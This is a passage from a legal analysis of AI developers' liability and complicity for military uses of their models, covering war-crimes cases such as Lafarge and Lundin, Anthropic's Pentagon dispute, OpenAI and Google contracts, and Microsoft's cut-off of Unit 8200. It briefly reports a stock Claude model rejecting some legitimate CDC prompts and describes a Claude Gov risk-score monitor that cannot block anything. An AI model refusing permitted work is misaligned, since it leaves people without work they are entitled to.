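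Only the terrorism charges have reached judgment. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people over €5.6 million paid to the Islamic State and two other armed groups, mostly in 2013 and 2014. According to the court's summary (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026), the defendants did not share the groups' ideology but knew where the money was going. The judges found no sign in the company's emails that the groups had simply extorted the money, and rejected the argument that French officials had asked the company to stay. They sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five. Lafarge was fined €1.125 million and shares liability for a customs penalty of €4.57 million. In the United States, Lafarge had already pleaded guilty over the payments in 2022 and agreed to pay $778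 million.

The former employees received no compensation. Under French case law, financing terrorism harms only the public interest, so the court rejected all the individuals' claims but accepted those of several associations. A complicity conviction would serve victims better, because crimes against humanity clearly harm individuals.

The judgment is not final because everyone convicted has appealed, and the investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity continues, according to IHRB's *The Lafarge case* (2026), published on 3 December. On 26 May the appeal court released Lafont and Herrault under supervision, with bail and a ban on leaving mainland France, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026).

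### The Lundin trial

The Swedish case is closer to military AI because a government's army is in the customer's position. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former executives of Lundin Oil, are accused of asking Sudan's government to make its military responsible for security at an exploration field during the country's second civil war. Prosecutors say this led to aerial bombing and the killing of civilians. The trial, the longest in Swedish history, ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026. Prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026).

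The court has postponed its judgment from 3 December to 17 February 2027 because it needs more time for drafting, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). One of the defence lawyers, Per E Samuelson, told Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, that anything short of full acquittal was unthinkable.

Companies cannot be convicted of crimes under Swedish law, but prosecutors have asked the court to fine Lundin's successor, Orrön Energy, and to confiscate profits, which they estimated in 2023 at about 2.4 billion kronor. Schneiter, who is Swiss, argued that Sweden could not try him, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2022. An American executive therefore could not assume that foreign nationality is a defence in a Swedish court.

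A conviction would weaken the argument that complicity requires a purely criminal customer. An acquittal would be harder to interpret, because the judges might accept the legal theory but find that the two men did not know enough.

### Amesys and Nexa

Two French investigations concern software for surveillance rather than targeting. In 2007 Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya technology for intercepting and analysing communications. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011. The Paris prosecutor saw too little reason to investigate, but an investigating judge opened a case in May 2012, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* recounts that Libyans then testified that the security services had identified them through surveillance before arresting and torturing them. Documents from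 Gaddafi's security services that emerged in 2016 reportedly showed extensive use of the technology against opponents.

In 2021 the judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. An appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives in November 2022 and cancelled those against the employees. The judges later appointed a technical expert. The case was still under investigation in April 2025, more than 13 years after the complaint.

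The Egyptian investigation has gone less well for the complainants. Nexa Technologies, which FIDH describes as the same company under a new name, sold a system called Cerebro to the government of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. Judges charged Nexa and four executives in 2021, but an appeal court quashed the charges in December 2022 and left the inquiry open, according to VOA Africa. Nexa Technologies (2024) says the charge fell because the product extracted only metadata, such as which addresses had connected to each other, French export officials had not refused the sale, and the customer had since removed the product. Export approval does not rule out complicity, but it makes it harder to argue that a seller knew it was helping with a crime.

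### When do public reports amount to knowledge?

Help given after a crime counts as complicity only if the helper promised it beforehand, so what an AI developer learned in March 2026 about the Minab strike of 28 February cannot make it complicit in that strike. That knowledge could count towards complicity in a similar later attack if the developer continued to supply the software.

The company would need to know that its customer was committing crimes, that its own product was contributing, and that both were likely to continue. Reports of civilian deaths alone would not establish this. Findings by a court or a UN mission would be stronger evidence than a newspaper article, and warnings from the company's own engineers would probably be the strongest. In the Lafarge case, the judges could rely on the company's own minutes.

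The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. He claimed he thought it was for the textile industry. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes, finding that he knew what Iraq would do with the chemical. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds. By the same logic, an executive who knows that an army often makes mistakes does not necessarily know that it is attacking civilians on purpose.

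Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, tried to establish executives' knowledge from public statements. In a 2025 report, she named dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir, and urged the ICC and national courts to investigate executives and firms. She noted that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had answered an accusation that the company's technology killed Palestinians by saying "mostly terrorists, that's true". Albanese treated this as a sign of knowledge and purpose at the top of the company. The remark suggests that Karp knew the army was using Palantir's products in attacks. But he was also claiming that most of the dead were lawful targets, so a defence lawyer would quote it too.

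### When there is no crime to assist

The strike on Minab may not have been a crime. The Rome Statute requires intent, so an officer who honestly believed the school was a barracks is not guilty under it, even if the mistake came from skipping an obvious check. If there was no crime, nobody can be an accomplice, whatever the software firm knew about its system's error rates.

American investigators concluded in 2016 that the errors behind the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz were not war crimes because the aircrew and ground forces had not known they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

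The recklessness standard from *Galić* would cover more cases, perhaps including Minab if officials knowingly bypassed warnings about old records. A company could then be complicit if it knew about that conduct and helped it continue, for instance by adding a way to silence the warnings. Merely selling a system that others used recklessly would not prove that the company knew.

In one unusual case, an engineer could be guilty even if no officer is. If an engineer deliberately put a school on a target list and the pilot bombed it in good faith, the engineer would be guilty of committing the crime through someone else, a form of liability the Rome Statute expressly allows.

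### The rights groups' warning to Anthropic

In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, Anthropic is challenging the Pentagon's retaliation for the company's limits on military use of Claude. On 13 March 2026 four organisations filed a brief supporting neither side. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that Claude, even without full autonomy, was already helping the department commit war crimes in Iran. They also warned that this put Anthropic, its officers and American officials at risk of domestic, foreign and possibly international prosecution.

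It argues that AI shortens the process of finding, tracking and killing a target from days or weeks to seconds, so human approvals become "little more than rubber stamps", as another of the four, the Abolitionist Law Center (2026), puts it. The groups say that large-scale attacks of this kind violate the rules on distinction, proportionality and necessity. They cite an estimate that the campaign had already killed more than 1,200 civilians.

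The case for prosecution is weaker than the brief suggests. An attack's speed does not determine whether it is lawful, so a prosecutor would have to identify particular strikes and show that somebody intended to hit civilians, or at least acted recklessly. The number of civilian deaths is not enough to show this. The prosecutor would also have to show that Claude contributed to those strikes and that Anthropic's officers knew. Proving Claude's contribution would be difficult because the system is classified. Amodei's statement that he did not know how the military had used the model would be central to the officers' defence, unless there was evidence that they had avoided finding out.

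The brief may still matter as a warning. Anthropic was a party to the case, so it can't plausibly deny having seen the allegations. Campaigners' allegations don't prove knowledge, but if a court later confirmed that the strikes were crimes, a prosecutor could ask why the company had not looked into them. The brief is public, so it may also serve as a warning to the developers that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

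### Who would bring the case?

Domestic prosecution is the least likely of the three. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under the War Crimes Act, and they answer to the administration that ordered the strikes. A later administration could decide to prosecute, but it would be charging a supplier for following the US military's orders, and the earlier president could already have pardoned the accused.

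European prosecutors have more independence, but they also have wide discretion, limited staff and governments that want good relations with Washington. Victims can use their rights under French law to get around a reluctant prosecutor, as the Amesys case shows. But when a French court's only basis for trying a foreigner for war crimes is that the suspect lives in France, only the national anti-terrorism prosecutor can start proceedings. A family would have an easier route against a French company.

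The United States has also negotiated agreements in which about 100 governments promise not to hand Americans to the ICC. The standard text covers all American nationals and expressly mentions contractors, so it would protect a software executive on a business trip as well as a soldier. Lawyers dispute whether ICC members can lawfully make such promises. The agreements do not stop a country from prosecuting an American in its own courts.

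In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who help the ICC investigate Americans or the nationals of certain allies without their governments' consent. That month the administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and it later sanctioned several judges and both deputy prosecutors. In July it sanctioned Albanese, soon after she published her report on the companies. Sanctions freeze any American assets and bar American firms from providing services to the people sanctioned, which can cut them off from banks and software even in Europe. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

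## How does each route affect what developers agree to deploy?

An AI developer determines much of its legal exposure when it signs a contract. Tort law, due diligence rules, export controls and criminal law all give it reasons to prefer some contract terms to others. Those reasons often conflict, and the companies that dealt with the American and Israeli militaries in 2025 and 2026 seem to have responded mostly to other pressures.

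### What a developer can choose

A developer's most basic choice is whether to sell to armed forces, and to which ones. If it does sell, it can offer its standard model or a customised one. Standard models are cheaper to supply but may refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's standard commercial model rejected some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency.

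The developer can run the model on servers it controls or give the customer a copy. If it hosts the model, it can correct faults, suspend the service and sometimes read the requests, unless the contract rules this out. It usually can't do any of these things when the customer runs a copy on its own network.

A contract can also forbid certain uses. Anthropic's usage policy lists applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Its terms for the Pentagon were looser and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

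The two sides must also agree on what the system logs and who can read the logs. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The monitor that produces them cannot block anything. Lastly, the developer decides what to tell the customer about the model's faults. It could report how often the model treats an old record as current.

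### What each route rewards

*Cisco* hardly affects what developers agree to deploy, because suits under the Alien Tort Statute had rarely succeeded against companies that supplied armies. Livshiz, Harkness and George (*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, 2026) advise companies that litigation risk has moved to state tort law and foreign law. They also expect campaigners to put more pressure on companies' investors and reputations.

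*Hencely* matters more. To use the contractor defence now, a company has to tie the conduct that the victims complain about to a specific federal policy, according to one defence lawyer in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). A developer therefore has a reason to make the military decide, in writing, design questions that could lead to deaths, such as how old a record can be before the software refuses to rank a building. This may lead an officer to think about a question that nobody would otherwise have asked, but a busy official may also sign a long specification without reading it, which would protect only the company.

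A supplier that hides a known danger loses the contractor defence, so a developer whose tests show that its model confuses old and current files should disclose the results. But a developer that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. Ordinary negligence law partly addresses this problem, because a company can be liable for failing to find a danger that a careful company would have found, but a court considers this only if the contractor defence fails.

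A developer is more exposed to liability for a stock model, since the government did not specify its flaws. Usage limits help, because if the military used the model for a purpose the contract ruled out, the developer could tell a jury that the customer had ignored its instructions. A developer that agrees to every lawful use gives up that argument, and could hardly claim that it did not expect anyone to use the model for targeting.

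Europe's due diligence directive gives large developers a small incentive to hand armies a copy of a model instead of running it for them. A developer that runs the model may have to examine the harm an army does with it, but would have no such duty for a copy it had handed over. Handing over a copy would also take away the developer's best means of noticing and stopping abuse.

Export controls instead favour stock models run on the developer's own servers, because foreign armies can generally use a commercial model remotely without an American licence, while a specialised targeting system needs approval. The controls also make customised work easier to sell to Britain and Australia than to Israel or Saudi Arabia.

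Criminal liability depends on what the company knew. A developer that receives credible evidence of war crimes has to stop contributing to them or risk prosecution, so its lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to look. Logs raise the same problem. If Anthropic could read Claude Gov's risk scores, it could notice misuse more easily, but a prosecutor could also ask how it responded to the scores. European civil law creates the opposite incentive, because under the new product liability rules a court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

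### An invented example of the cost

Suppose a developer has a $200 million contract, the maximum value of the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, and expects a $40 million profit. During the contract, a strike planned with its model kills 160 people. Both the profit and the strike are invented. Suppose also that a court awards $3 million for each death, the amount the jury gave each Abu Ghraib plaintiff as compensation, according to the legal directory Chambers, before *Cisco* undid the verdict. Those three men had survived torture, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a jury would award for a death.

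Total damages would be 160 × $3 million, or $480 million. The $40 million profit is about 8% of that. If the developer thinks it has more than an 8% chance of having to pay, its expected damages exceed its profit and it should not sign.

The size of the award strongly affects how likely liability must be to cancel the developer's profit. With the punitive damages that the Abu Ghraib jury added, the award would be $14 million per death and $2.24 billion in total, and a chance of less than 2% would cancel the profit. At the roughly $6,000 that the military paid for each death at Kunduz, the total would be under $1 million, and the developer could sign the contract even if it were certain to pay. Whether a judge applies Californian or Iranian rules on damages could therefore matter as much as the strength of the family's case.

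The 8% applies to the combined chance that the strike happens and the families sue the developer, win and collect. If there is a 10% chance of such a strike and the families then have a 10% chance of success, the combined chance is 1%. Expected damages are then $4.8 million, or 12% of the profit, so the developer signs.

But even if liability is far too weak to stop a sale, it could still lead the developer to add a safeguard. Suppose that an automatic check for outdated records costs $2 million and halves the chance of the strike. The check would be worth buying because it would save the developer $2.4 million in expected damages. If the families' chance of success were only 1%, it would save $240,000, and a developer that cared only about damages would leave it out.

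### Indemnities and insurance

A developer may be able to get the US government to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's uninsured losses from risks that the Pentagon classes as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The promise can extend to claims by outsiders for death or injury, but not to losses from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior officials. The Army gave the contractor KBR such an indemnity for repairs to Iraqi oil facilities in 2003, and KBR invoked it when American soldiers sued over exposure to a toxic chemical at one of the sites.

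No AI developer appears to have disclosed such an indemnity. To grant one, officials would have to accept that AI targeting is unusually hazardous. That would be awkward for the administration, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asserts that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, told Bloomberg Law that companies may now negotiate for indemnities, and that those left with uncovered risk will have to add it to their prices. In the invented example, passing on the expected damages would raise the contract price by 2.4%, which might lead the buyer to choose a safer product. An indemnity would shift the damages to the government and so remove the developer's financial reason to install the $2 million check, unless the government insisted on it.

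The SAFETY Act of 2002 is less useful to a military supplier. It limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products after a terrorist attack, normally to the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires them to carry, and rules out punitive damages. A company whose software scans crowds at a stadium could benefit. The act generally covers only unlawful attacks that cause harm in the United States, so it would not apply to an American air strike on Iran.

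Private insurance has large gaps too. Ordinary business liability policies usually exclude war. Fluet, the law firm where Panzer works, warned contractors in an article for Chambers that these policies and the cover they buy for employees abroad might not pay for claims like those over Abu Ghraib. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not let insurers pay punitive damages. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that did agree to cover a targeting system would probably want to see test results first, and that requirement might do more for civilians than the payout.

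### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over usage limits, and liability to victims played no visible part. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

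Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make it provide Claude without them.

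On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Missiles hit the school in Minab the next day. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have kept Claude out of planning that strike, because Maven proposes targets for people to approve and the victims were not Americans under surveillance. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei had said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

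Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The Pentagon had first justified its action by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems, but by then neither side disputed that the company had no such access. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

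On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law concerns sabotage and its history is about hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

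Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work. According to Constantin, its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

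Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the designation could cut the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, according to S&P Global. Even the low end is many times the $4.8 million of expected damages in the invented example. A developer that compares the two will worry much more about offending its customer than about being sued by the customer's victims.

The appeals court's ruling also weakens the incentive to warn. In January, Amodei had sent the Pentagon a detailed email about how the company's models behave and fail, which is close to the disclosure that the contractor defence rewards. A developer can still send such an email and let the customer use the system as it likes, but if it also refuses the dangerous use, the ruling lets the Pentagon treat the refusal as a security risk.

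The White House has since tried to prevent a repetition. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a ban on "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The ban limits what a hosting company can do about abuse, even where European or criminal law would encourage it to act. It could also help a developer in court, since a company that needs permission to change a fielded system can blame the government if officials refuse a correction.

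### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's ban, allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists several protections: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls its own safety filters, and its engineers with security clearances stay involved. The company says it will not support using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

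The published clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, and it cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The date matters because the June memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days. The published terms do not forbid using the models to rank buildings for an officer to approve.

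Customers and staff soon made OpenAI change the deal. Users pushed Claude above ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. At least one senior employee resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers, but the terms for foreigners under attack stayed the same.

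OpenAI's safeguards could make the company easier to sue. If a filter it runs fails to catch a dangerous request, a court would struggle to treat the failure as the military's own decision, which is what *Hencely* requires for preemption. OpenAI's engineers may also learn more than Anthropic could about how the military uses the models. A developer that keeps control to prevent harm takes on more legal risk than one that hands over the model without asking how it will be used.

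Google's record shows how the pressures have changed. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, and it let the contract lapse. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

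In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees urged it to refuse, according to The Next Web. The contract includes a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee about surveillance that Google's lacks, though he noted that OpenAI had published only part of the contract. Google has called its terms a responsible way to support national security, according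 to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

Google's employees had much less influence than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal forums where they once organised. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered for refusing them.

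Google's duty to adjust filters may protect it legally. If officials order in writing that a particular filter be turned off, that change looks like a military specification. The rest of Gemini remains a stock product, for which Google has a weaker defence.

The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Google had also left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The contractor defence is strongest for products built to military specifications, so Google gave up work with more protection from tort claims and accepted work with less. It was probably thinking more about its reputation and staff than about damages.

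### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company withdrawing services from a military customer because of harm to foreign civilians. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, stored Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

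Smith told staff he knew many of them cared about the subject. About a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over Gaza, according to The New Arab. Microsoft presented the cut-off as enforcement of its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. No court or regulator had ordered it, and the complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator came only in December. Journalists, employees and the company's reputation seem to have mattered most, although lawyers may have worried about data stored in Europe.

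The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If it did, the surveillance may have continued with little interruption after Microsoft stopped helping.

### Would liability make military AI safer?

Supporters of liability can argue that developers know better than anyone how their models fail and can often fix a fault cheaply. Crootof observes that military contractors normally have strong reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and she calls private companies a structurally insufficient check on the Pentagon. She wants governments to compensate victims partly because careless leaders may find it harder to dismantle a duty to pay than an internal safety programme, and that reasoning also applies to suits against companies.

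The events of 2025 and 2026 give another reason to allow lawsuits, which are one of the few kinds of pressure that victims can start themselves. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated protect mainly Americans, who can apply pressure through their votes and subscriptions. People in Minab cannot leave ChatGPT in large enough numbers to affect OpenAI, and they cannot protest as Google employees. Microsoft's decision shows that journalists and employees sometimes act on behalf of foreign civilians, but these efforts depend on leaks and public attention.

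Opponents reply that careful companies would leave and others would take the work. The Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work within months. Liability would also deter small companies less, because they can lose no more than their assets. In the invented example, a 10% chance of liability gives a large company an expected loss of $48 million, more than the $40 million profit, so it would turn the contract down. A start-up with $50 million in assets would have an expected loss of only $5 million, so it would sign. The military could also adapt an open-weight model itself, which the June memorandum expressly allows, and then the families would have only the government to sue.

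Lawsuits could drive developers out of the military market, as they drove most American manufacturers of a whooping cough vaccine out of theirs in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A similar levy on military AI contracts would keep suppliers in business and compensate victims, but it would give developers little reason to build safer systems unless the rate depended on each developer's record.

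The fear that companies will stop supplying the military is more persuasive for strict liability than for negligence. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the rule should favour careful companies over careless ones. But juries make mistakes, and a cautious, wealthy company may not trust one to judge a classified system fairly. Requiring every supplier to carry minimum insurance would reduce the start-up's advantage, if insurers were willing to sell it.

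At present levels of risk, developers show little sign of the withdrawal from military work that opponents of liability predict. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it refused two uses, Google left the drone contest after an ethics review, and Microsoft acted on a newspaper investigation. None cited the prospect of paying victims. Moderate liability for negligence would probably change how developers build and document their systems more than it would change who sells them.

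Even a developer willing to add safeguards would need its customer's cooperation. Militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, as Lewis pointed out, and under the June memorandum a company needs approval to materially change a system in use. A developer worried about negligence claims could still propose a check for outdated records and ask for a written answer. A refusal from the Pentagon would help the developer in court and would also be evidence that somebody had known about the danger.
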